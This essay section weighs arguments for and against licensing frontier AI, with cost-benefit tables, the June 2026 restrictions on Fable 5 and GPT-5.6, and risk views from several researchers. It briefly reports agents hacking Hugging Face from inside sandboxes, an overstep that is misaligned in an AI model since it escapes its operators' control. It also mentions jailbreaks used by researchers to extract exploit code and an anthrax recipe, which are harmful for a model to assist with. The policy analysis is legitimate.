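
His other case is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 American law that requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Tabarrok treats it as the most that AI safety campaigners could hope for, since environmentalists won a powerful law that constrained the government itself. But he says NEPA now exempts oil, gas and highways but not solar farms, wind farms or high-speed rail, and its paperwork hurts a clean-energy start-up far more than it hurts Shell. As a result, the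 law now obstructs efforts to cut carbon emissions. He thinks AI campaigners are likely to repeat the environmentalists' mistake because many of them want permits for models much like those NEPA requires for construction.

He also warns that officials can respond to a fear by applying it to a different issue. When Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Other senators at the hearing asked about royalties for local newspapers and for the country singer Garth Brooks.

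### Replies to Tabarrok

Tabarrok also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers objected. One, a former libertarian who recognised the reasoning, said it showed only that governments will regulate AI badly by default. That is much weaker than the claim in the title, because campaigners ask for specific rules, and some specific rules work. The reader listed the Clean Air Act, the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals, and Sarbanes-Oxley, which tightened the auditing of American companies. For NEPA to count against AI rules, Tabarrok would have to show that failures like it are more common than these successes or resemble AI more closely.

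Tabarrok answered that NEPA's supporters did get the specific powers they asked for, and that officials later repurposed them. That is a fair reply about NEPA, but it doesn't explain why the ban on leaded petrol lasted. One likely reason is that any laboratory can measure the lead in petrol, so a refiner can't satisfy the ban with a well-written document. NEPA requires a study, which a company with good lawyers can produce for almost any project.

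On this comparison, many frontier AI rules look more like NEPA than like the lead ban, because they require plans, reports and assessments, and there is no agreed measure yet of how dangerous a model is. The annual audits in Illinois are closer to Sarbanes-Oxley, whose costs are still disputed. Tabarrok's analogy is therefore a reasonable argument, to some extent, against rules about paperwork, but it would be much weaker if testers could agree on what to measure.

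Another reader disputed the nuclear analogy. A state can restrict private companies and still spend heavily on military AI, or do neither, so these are separate choices. Because companies do much of the basic research for commercial reasons, rules that slow them would also slow the armies that use their work. This seems right about AI, where private companies build the most capable systems. By contrast, governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves, before there was a civilian industry to regulate.

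A third objection was that Tabarrok compares regulation with an unavailable alternative. Bad rules will come anyway, so the practical choice is whether to have a few good ones among them. The commenter cited Germany, whose investment in solar research in the early 2000s helped the climate worldwide. People could support that investment without backing restrictions on nuclear power. The commenter also argued that experts who campaign for narrow safety rules are one more interest group, and that if they stay away, copyright holders and unions will write the law without them. Tabarrok conceded that this was fair but repeated that fear of AI can lead to other bad policies.

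### Cochrane and the case for waiting

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in his 2024 essay *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy", a thesis quoted in Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*. His central conclusion, as Sooran explains in *Cochrane's Law*, is that governments shouldn't regulate AI until they have seen what it does and what costs it imposes.

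Cochrane was answering people such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, who warns in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* that when a technology disrupts society, "all kinds of unforeseen consequences can follow". Cochrane thinks this counts against early regulation, because officials can't foresee the consequences either. He argues that nobody predicted what the printing press or the internet would do, and that people who tried to manage the effects of new technologies in advance often did harm. He trusts competition among companies, newspapers and universities to correct problems as they appear. He also fears that officials who regulate AI that communicates with the public will become censors.

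The essay is about jobs, democracy and public debate, where there is usually time to correct mistakes. Applying its reasoning to catastrophes requires a further argument, because waiting for experience would then mean waiting for the first disaster or near miss.

Waiting can still make sense, depending on when the danger arrives. Suppose the risk over the next ten years is 5%, and a rule written today would remove a twentieth of it, or 0.25 percentage points. A better rule, written after two years of experience, would remove a fifth of the remaining risk. If the risk is spread evenly, 4 points remain after two years and the later rule removes 0.8, so it is better to wait. But if 4 of the 5 points fall in the first two years, only 1 point remains and the later rule removes 0.2, so it is better to act now.

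If the total risk were 10%, all these figures would double and the choice would stay the same. So Cochrane's advice depends on how soon the danger comes and how much officials would learn, and hardly at all on how large the danger is. Congress could also pass the weak rule now and replace it later. Someone who rejects that option has to argue that bad rules are hard to remove, which is a worry about decay.

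### What a higher risk estimate changes

A higher estimate of the danger weakens these doubts less than it weakens most other objections. The net gain from a rule is p × r × L − C − a × L. When p rises by one percentage point, the net gain changes by 1% of r × L, so for a given L, the effect of a higher risk estimate depends entirely on r, the rule's effectiveness.

The table uses the hypothetical rule from earlier, which costs $100 billion and is meant to prevent a $50 trillion disaster. It shows the rule's net gain under four opinions of the regulators who would run it, assuming the rule creates no separate danger.

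| Risk estimate | Rule removes 10% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes none | Raises the risk by 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −$50 billion | −$95 billion | −$100 billion | −$125 billion |
| 5% | +$150 billion | −$75 billion | −$100 billion | −$225 billion |
| 20% | +$900 billion | $0 | −$100 billion | −$600 billion |
| 50% | +$2,400 billion | +$150 billion | −$100 billion | −$1,350 billion |

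People who think regulators are weak will still support frontier AI rules if they think the risk is high enough, but people who think regulators are useless will not. Those who agree with Tabarrok that government control makes the worst dangers worse have more reason to oppose the rules when they think the risk is higher, because government control would then do more harm.

Few people are certain about r, so they are more open to persuasion than the last two columns suggest. Suppose someone thinks the rule is equally likely to reduce the risk by 10% and to raise it by 5%. The average is a 2.5% reduction, so the break-even risk estimate is 8%. If they think the increase is twice as likely as the reduction, the average is zero and no risk estimate is high enough to justify the rule. For people with these views, evidence about how officials behave matters far more than another survey about extinction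 risk.

The formula treats r and p as separate, but officials also react to danger. They may work harder and hire better people when frightened, or they may panic. The American government's actions in June 2026 are a test case.

### The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter ordering it, under export control law, to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality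 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the models were already in use, so officials or competitors could repeat the test.

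Two weeks later, the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed. It sent the government names of customers and received feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default".

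Both restrictions ended quickly. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public regained access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a post that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A week later, after government tests, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would be generally available on 9 July. A White House official then told reporters that "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official cited the president's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing.

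Dean Ball wrote on 26 June that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that he meant this literally and that the administration didn't know either. Around the same time, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI, whose model the government was then holding back, so he was not neutral, but the record supports him. A cabinet secretary announced an approval, and a week later the White House denied that approvals existed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, likewise concluded that the country was running a licensing system while officially denying it, and that officials were making up the rules as they went.

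The order on Fable seems to have removed little risk. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but in Anthropic's own tests the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The weeks offline were expensive because developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up (Ball, quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn reports that the order also led customers in Europe and America to start looking for alternatives they could run themselves. The best of those are Chinese models with open weights, and anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards. In the formula, r was close to zero, C was large and a may have been positive.

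The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are easier to defend. They began before release, so nobody lost a tool they relied on, and they lasted under two weeks. They also gave government testers time with a model whose hacking skills were close to those of Mythos.

Critics of the administration saw political motives as well as ignorance. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball described a mixture of real security concern, little understanding of frontier AI, and politics. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so a grudge was plausible. OpenAI also faced limits, which suggests that the models' abilities mattered, but it received only a request and kept some customers, while Anthropic was given an order and lost all of its customers.

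Tabarrok's predictions look half right. He expected governments to neglect catastrophic risk in favour of short-term gains, yet this government held up the flagship products of two of the country's most valuable companies. But it did so because of the danger of cyberattacks, which is national and immediate, and so the kind he says politicians do care about. The order of release also fits his account. Selected institutions got back the version with fewer safeguards five days before the public got back the safer one, though there was a good reason to put defenders first.

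### Improvised and legislated rules

Supporters of legislation drew the opposite lesson from the same weeks. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that the events were "what happens in the absence of actual regulation". It said lawmakers had ignored years of proposals and left officials with no thresholds or specific authority. Anthropic responded by asking for a law, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

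Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, made a similar point with an imaginary country that has a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A company releases a useful but dangerous medicine, a few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country goes from almost no rules to incomprehensibly strict ones.

If Ball is right that alarmed officials will act with or without a law, the rule should be compared with what they would do without one. Suppose they would improvise restrictions that cost $80 billion and remove no risk. The hypothetical $100 billion rule then costs only $20 billion more than the alternative, and its break-even estimate falls from 2% to 0.4%. For someone who thinks the rule would remove just 1% of the risk, the estimate falls from 20% to 4%. The reader who told Tabarrok that bad rules come anyway was making this argument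 without the numbers. The argument depends on the law stopping officials from improvising, and a president could still use export controls after Congress passed a licensing act.

A law also can't easily protect a regulator from the president. At the end of June, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz writes in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that if Congress created a commission to license training runs, its leaders would have no protection from being fired. This makes doubts about regulators' incentives stronger than they were when Tabarrok wrote, at least in the United States.

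Ball's answer is to have elected politicians decide how safe is safe enough, and technical bodies under government supervision work out how to measure it. Private auditors would start from the state laws and the companies' own safety frameworks, and would examine each company as a whole, not each model. This would take much of the technical judgement away from politicians, but the auditors' supervisors would still answer to the president.

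### What government testers can do

Britain offers the best evidence that a government can understand frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its staff used thousands of automated prompts to get a chatbot to give a recipe for making anthrax at home, and they broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. When Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days later.

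The institute finds recruiting hard because it pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year. Even so, many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. It also has no power to regulate. Companies don't tell its researchers how they train their models, and the institute keeps much of its work private.

The American equivalent began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed again this autumn. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes its troubles in 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November the centre still had no permanent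 head, had stopped publishing its research, and was informally reporting to a White House office.

| | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus part of a $10 million loan |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | About 28, if the $10 million went on nothing else |
| Publication | Publishes some findings and shares others privately | Stopped publishing in 2026 |
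| Power to block a model | None | None |

The American staff figure is an upper limit, calculated by dividing the budget by $350,000, which IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates as the full yearly cost of one technical employee. IFP thinks the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the centre permanent by law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

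Officials' ignorance about the model was therefore partly their own choice. According to Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz, the centre was under an order to stop work for most of the dispute over Fable. By Anthropic's account, the centre's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Officials had experts who could assess the model, but they switched off a product used by hundreds of millions of people before they had that assessment. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep working and to allow it to publish where possible.

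In 2024, one reader told Tabarrok that he was too pessimistic because a member of President Biden's cabinet had just put Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, in a senior post at the American institute. Another reader, who worked at the British institute, praised its staff but called its existence "contingent and precious". The American institute's history since then fits the second reader's description better. Even if good people build a competent agency, a later administration can hollow it out in a few months.

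Competent testing also creates a problem for licensing. If the British institute finds serious flaws in every leading model, a rule requiring models to have none would block them all. Anthropic made the same complaint about the June order. A licensing office would have to judge how bad a flaw is, which is harder than finding one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a way to judge this. Their proposal scores each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it.

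The Amazon technique would have scored low on the scale's first measure, since eight other models could do the same thing. A published standard like this would have given officials a reason to wait in June. But the companies that a licensing office would judge are writing the standard, and the American centre, with $10 million a year, has few people to check their work.

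## People who think the risk is high and still oppose licensing

Several people who take the danger of AI seriously oppose licensing, though a one in ten chance of AI killing everyone would seem to be a good reason to want even a badly staffed licensing office. Some expect licensing to increase the danger, and some fear the people who would grant the licences. Others object that people would die because of a delay, or want a ban instead.

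Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives examples of high estimates. Elon Musk has said about 20%, Amodei 10% to 25%, and Hinton 10% to 20%, though Hinton added that any such number is only a "gut feeling". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%. So 10% is near the bottom of the high range, though still well above the median estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

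Many of the relevant arguments come from comments on the forum LessWrong in April 2024, under Tabarrok's essay against AI regulation. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued against strong rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just left OpenAI, replied to both. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explained his views on the podcast 80,000 Hours the same year.

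In 2023, the blogger 1a3orn published *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. That July, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which offers free machine learning courses, argued against licensing on different grounds in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). The most mathematical treatment is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as people can.

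| Person | Stated risk estimate | View of frontier AI rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matthew Barnett (2024) | Not much higher than 10% | Against very strong controls, but open to a one-year pause |
| Vitalik Buterin (2024–25) | 8% or 9%, down from about 10% | Liability first, then a worldwide pause on computing if that isn't enough |
| Richard Ngo (2024) | None | Strong rules could cause an existential catastrophe themselves |
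| 1a3orn (2023) | None | Heavy rules would probably raise the risk of extinction |
| Howard (2023) | None | Against licensing, for rules on risky uses and for disclosure |
| Bostrom (2026) | None (tries values from 1% to 99%) | No recommendation, but leans towards reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (2024) | At least 10%, by implication | For public reporting, or a single international AGI project |
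| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) | Near certainty | For a worldwide ban |

Only Barnett and Buterin put a number on the risk and also argue against strong controls. So fewer people openly combine a high estimate with opposition to licensing than it seems, and some of the best arguments for that position come from people who never said how worried they were.

### Rules that raise the risk

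Ngo wrote that people who put the risk at 10% had until recently been natural allies of people who put it above 80%. He thought the alliance was ending because the rules the more worried group wants have a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He said the rules could lead to permanent totalitarian rule, or to governments taking over alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, and doing it worse than companies. He wasn't sure how likely either was.

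Suppose a strict AI regime would halve the risk from AI but bring a 10% chance of permanent totalitarian rule (invented figures). Someone who puts the AI risk at 10% would expect the regime to remove 5 percentage points of risk and add 10, while someone who puts it at 80% would expect it to remove 40 points and add 10. The break-even estimate is 20%, so these two people could agree about the regime's effects and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

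The objection that government control would make alignment work worse gets stronger as the risk estimate rises, because worse work would multiply the existing risk. If government control made failure a fifth more likely, a 10% risk would become 12% and an 80% risk would become 96%. But the objection applies mainly to a government that builds AI itself or directs the companies' research, whereas a licensing office only judges what companies have built. It is also a guess, since no government has tried to align a frontier model.

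Kokotajlo told Tabarrok that "regulation often sucks or misfires, but we have to try", because a world without rules on AGI was even more likely to end in disaster. Ngo distrusted this way of arguing and quoted Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, who says people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so their actions matter most if they are wrong, and in that case they should not have taken drastic risks.

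Garrabrant's advice is sound when nothing would help much if the pessimist is right. It is weaker if a rule could cut a 90% risk to 60%, because the rule would then do the most good in the case where the pessimist is right. He was also warning against people taking big risks unilaterally, which describes a lone activist better than a legislature passing a law.

Kokotajlo answered that Ngo's reasoning would also rule out operating on a patient who is likely to die without surgery. He said he had raised regulatory capture many times in their conversations, and thought he had even called it the most likely outcome. He also opposed simply adding regulation. He wanted particular rules that would work if officials carried them out well, and he worried a great deal about whether officials would do so. He asked Ngo which rules, seriously proposed by people who put the risk above 80%, had a significant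 chance of causing a catastrophe. Ngo didn't reply in the thread.

Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal would put all AGI research in one United Nations project, where many countries could see the work, bring their own experts and vote on each major training run. People who fear tyranny could object that this would concentrate the whole technology in one institution. Kokotajlo thinks some regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. Wei Dai, a commenter whose parents had lived under it, agreed that AGI itself raises that risk and that a pause would give people time to prepare. Another commenter said extinction would be better than a stagnant totalitarian state. For someone who believes that, even a small chance of tyranny could outweigh a large cut in the risk of extinction.

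1a3orn makes the case against heavy rules through four short stories:

- A safety engineer suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities and has spent two months looking for them without success. Her manager orders her to stop and fix its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos. The agency won't approve the model without that fix, and everyone knows its rules are out of date.
- A small team wants computing time for a harmless experiment on how models work inside. The agency keeps refusing, while it approves huge requests from leading AI companies and arms manufacturers, which know how to fill in the forms.
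- A hit film about an AI apocalypse frightens the United States into shutting its AI companies. Researchers move abroad, and within four years AI is as advanced as before but in countries that care less about safety.
- A licensing law for large training runs outlaws the useful open models. Everyone has to buy AI from a few companies, which grow until they produce most of what America makes.

The blogger doesn't expect all four patterns to occur but strongly expects more than one if heavy rules pass. The stories illustrate mechanisms but aren't evidence of how often they occur. The June 2026 order on Fable gives some support to the story about research moving abroad, because it sent customers looking for alternatives, the best of which were Chinese. However, that order came without any licensing law.

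In the first three stories, rules increase the AI risk itself by wasting safety work or moving development to careless places. If such a rule raises the risk by a fixed proportion, it does more harm when the risk is higher, so someone who puts the risk at 80% should take these stories more seriously than someone who puts it at 1%.

Many people with high estimates think even a clumsy rule has the benefit of slowing AI down. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another post from 2023, predicted that companies would pass off dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid fresh approval, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX 8. Readers replied that even badly made regulation raises costs, discourages investors and limits how many companies can compete. That works if the slowdown is general, but if only one country slows down, the result may be 1a3orn's third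 story.

### The danger of concentrated power

Howard thinks licensing would do the most damage in the scenario its supporters have in mind, where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If AI instead stops improving before it could destroy society, he thinks licensing would be a needless burden, but one we can live with.

He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so no developer can guarantee that the model itself is safe. A developer could meet a strict safety standard only by keeping the full model inside the company and giving everyone else a narrow, filtered service. But people with the full model can retrain it, study how it works inside and use it to build better models, so they would pull further ahead of those who only have the service. A licensing board would then decide who may join them, which could make it the most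 powerful group in the world.

Howard adds that the full models would leak anyway, because they are only numbers that thieves can copy. He expects leaks to spread power in the worst way, with criminals, spies and rich states obtaining the models while people who obey the law go without. He also thinks limits on computing power would fail unless governments monitored everybody's computers, because volunteers could train a model together over the internet.

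He doesn't claim that disaster is likely. He wrote that "we have time" and cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. That forecast already looks far too slow, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because faster progress towards very powerful AI would make the question of who controls it more urgent.

The weak point in Howard's argument is its comparison with a world without licensing. No American law required a licence, yet only a handful of models had passed the usual computing threshold by 2026, so the cost of training already concentrates the technology. The main check on that concentration is open models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. The argument is therefore strong against a licence that covers open models and fairly weak against one that covers only the few largest developers.

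Howard also says that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He would instead regulate uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and audit the riskiest connections in advance. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face from inside sandboxes, so a model can reach outside systems before any customer uses it. Howard could call that a use too, but then rules on use would have to cover the developer's internal work, and they would be much like rules on development.

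Buterin fears both AI that kills everyone and an all-powerful organisation set up to prevent it, which he called "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". On 80,000 Hours he said he had lowered his estimate of the risk from about 10% to 9% or 8%, mainly because AI seemed to have improved less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before.

He also explained how the pace of progress affects the balance of power. If every AI project grows at the same exponential rate, their relative strength stays the same. If growth speeds up as a project becomes more capable, a small lead gets bigger. For example, if one project starts 10% ahead of another and each project's annual growth rate is proportional to its capability, starting at about 10%, the leader is 22% ahead after five years and eleven times as capable after nine. In that world, publishing today's models would not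 keep power spread out for long, so openness would not solve the problem Howard raises.

Buterin's policy fits his two fears. According to Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution*, he would start with liability rules and support a pause on industrial-scale computer hardware only if he became convinced these weren't enough. Windows Central reports that the pause he has in mind would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. He wants it to apply to all the hardware or none of it, and Bitcoinist quotes him saying there would be "no practical way to authorize one device" without authorising every other device too.

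Licensing lets officials choose who may continue. Buterin's switch is designed to remove that choice, since whoever controlled it could stop everyone but couldn't exempt a friend. That would still be an alarming power, and Buterin admits that persuading the world to adopt the switch would be very hard.

### The lives that a delay would cost

Barnett argues that advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing, so if it arrives later, people it would have saved will die. He cares mainly about people alive today, including his own family and friends, and he doesn't want to sacrifice them for a slightly better chance that the species survives.

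Before the pandemic, about 0.7% of the world's population died each year. If AI would have prevented those deaths, a one-year pause results in the deaths of 0.7% of humanity, so it must lower the chance of everyone dying by at least 0.7 percentage points to avoid a net loss of life. The share of the risk it must remove is 0.7% divided by the risk estimate. The ten-year column below assumes a constant death rate.

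| Risk estimate | Share a one-year pause must remove | Share a ten-year pause must remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 70% | Impossible |
| 5% | 14% | Impossible |
| 10% | 7% | 70% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 35% |
| 80% | 0.9% | 9% |

Kokotajlo accepted that, for people who mostly want to help those now alive, a pause must improve humanity's chances by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. He thought a one-year pause around the time AGI arrives would improve them by at least ten points, which is at least fourteen times that threshold, and would give half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett replied that if the risk is not much higher than 10%, hardly anything could have an effect that large. He found it plausible that a pause could exceed 0.7 points but doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer. They therefore disagree about both the risk (p) and how much a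 pause would reduce it (r), and if the risk were 80%, Barnett's test would be very easy to pass.

Barnett's bar is probably too high. A commenter pointed out that the relevant number is the risk if someone builds AGI. If Barnett's 10% includes an even chance that nobody does, the risk from building it is 20%, and a pause just before launch needs to remove only 3.5% of that risk. If AI would eventually prevent only half of all deaths, the required reduction halves again. People who die in an ordinary year are also older than average, so they lose fewer years of life than the average victim of extinction would, unless AI extends life enormously.

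Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. The average person can expect about 40 more years of life, or about 1,400 if superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

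He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, while other writers compare it to Russian roulette. Kokotajlo had used the surgery comparison to defend risky regulation. The comparison makes sense for both of them because each assumes that doing nothing leads to death, from old age in his case and from AI in Kokotajlo's.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. Waiting a year exposes the average person to a 2.5% chance of dying first, since 1 ÷ 40 is 2.5%. In return, safety work lowers the risk of the launch. If the risk is 10% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, a year's wait gains only about one point, so it is better to launch at once. If the risk is 50%, the same work gains about five points, and waiting is better. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives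 these waiting times:

| Risk removed by each year of safety work | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s). Here m₀ is the yearly chance of death before AGI (2.5%), m₁ is the yearly chance afterwards (0.07%), and s is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (10.5% if it drops by a tenth each year). That gives 2.43 ÷ 13.0, so even someone who waits most of a decade accepts about a 19% chance that everyone dies.

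Much of this impatience comes from the 2.5% yearly chance of death that Bostrom gives everyone. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of humanity. For a delay of a few years, 0.75% is much more accurate, because most of today's population is not old yet. Using it in the same formula lowers the launch threshold from about 19% to about 6%. Someone who estimates the risk at 10% should then wait almost five years (a little less as the population ages) instead of launching at once.

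His more detailed models also allow for the possibility that people value the 1,000th year of life less than the 50th, and that safety work may go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In most of these models, the best plan is to get to AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full release. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10% of the risk in each of those years. The best pause once AGI arrives is under four months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. He accepts that a breakthrough in anti-ageing medicine would justify far longer waits.

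The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should be the most eager to launch, but Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. The paper deliberately leaves out future generations. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. Soares would object that launching gambles with the lives of billions who never agreed to it. And if AI could bring permanent servitude, which is worse than an early death, adding up years of life understates the danger.

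None of this is an argument against licensing in particular, and Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. His model with safety tests works rather like a licence, because the developer launches if the tests go well and otherwise waits. He thinks a rule allowing AGI only once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that precise enough criteria would be difficult to write. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading company uses up some of its own lead, because that needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He admits, however, that leads now last only a few months.

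### A ban in place of a licence

People with very high risk estimates object that licensing would still allow some dangerous models, and that the risks add up. If each model approved by a good licensing office has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the chances are independent, twenty approvals carry a 33% chance of catastrophe and thirty-five carry about 51%. Models from the same company probably share faults, so the real total could be lower. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms.

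Kokotajlo objects that licensing is too easy to corrupt. In 2024 he thought the rules under discussion, which mostly combined tests of a model's abilities with measures to limit the dangers found, ran a high risk of capture. If captured, they would amount to a pause that didn't apply to the big companies that most needed one. He said his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. He thought some complicated proposals were better in principle than a pause and politically easier to pass, but a simple pause appealed to him because it is harder to capture.

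A ban on large training runs, like the ban on leaded petrol, is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can tell whether a data centre is idle much more easily than whether a model is safe. Officials with no licences to grant also have fewer favours to sell. Lobbyists could still fight over the size at which the ban starts and who is exempt.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A national pause might exempt the military, which would move AI into secret projects aimed at destruction. An international one might tempt some countries to cheat, and the system for catching them might become totalitarian. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, leading to a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. The pause might also never end. Most of these dangers also arise under a strict licensing regime, but a worldwide ban makes a permanent halt more likely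 because nobody could continue development.

The dangers a ban adds are easier to accept when the risk from AI is high. If the risk is 80%, a ten-year ban passes Barnett's test by removing 9% of it, but if the risk is 10%, the ban has to remove 70%. Support for a ban therefore grows with the risk estimate. People who favor a ban for this reason oppose licensing because they think it is too weak, while libertarians think it is too strict. They don't have to vote against a licensing bill unless they expect it to satisfy the public and use up the political will for something stronger.

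Kokotajlo wrote that he would be happy with a pause but didn't expect one, because the companies were too powerful. At minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret, and to publish the goals and limits each system is supposed to have, with the evidence that it has them. These transparency rules are somewhat stronger than the state laws now in force, and he could support them without trusting an official to judge any model.

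### The awkwardness of 10%

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours and also puts the risk at around 10%, called that "almost a maximally inconvenient probability" for deciding what to do. At one in a thousand, he said, the benefits of AI would far outweigh the risk and it would make sense to speed up, while at one in two it would be crazy to carry on as now. Buterin compared the problem to COVID, which he thought was so hard politically because it was only moderately deadly. A plague that killed 45% of the people it infected would have united everyone behind closing things down at once.

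If the estimated risk is 10%, modest changes in other assumptions can change whether a pause is worthwhile. By Barnett's test, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it removes 10% of the risk, but not if it removes 5%. If the estimated risk is 80%, both pauses easily pass. So if new evidence raised everyone's estimate to 80%, Barnett would have little reason to oppose a short pause, unless he still thought it would do nothing for safety. Buterin would probably want to use his worldwide switch.

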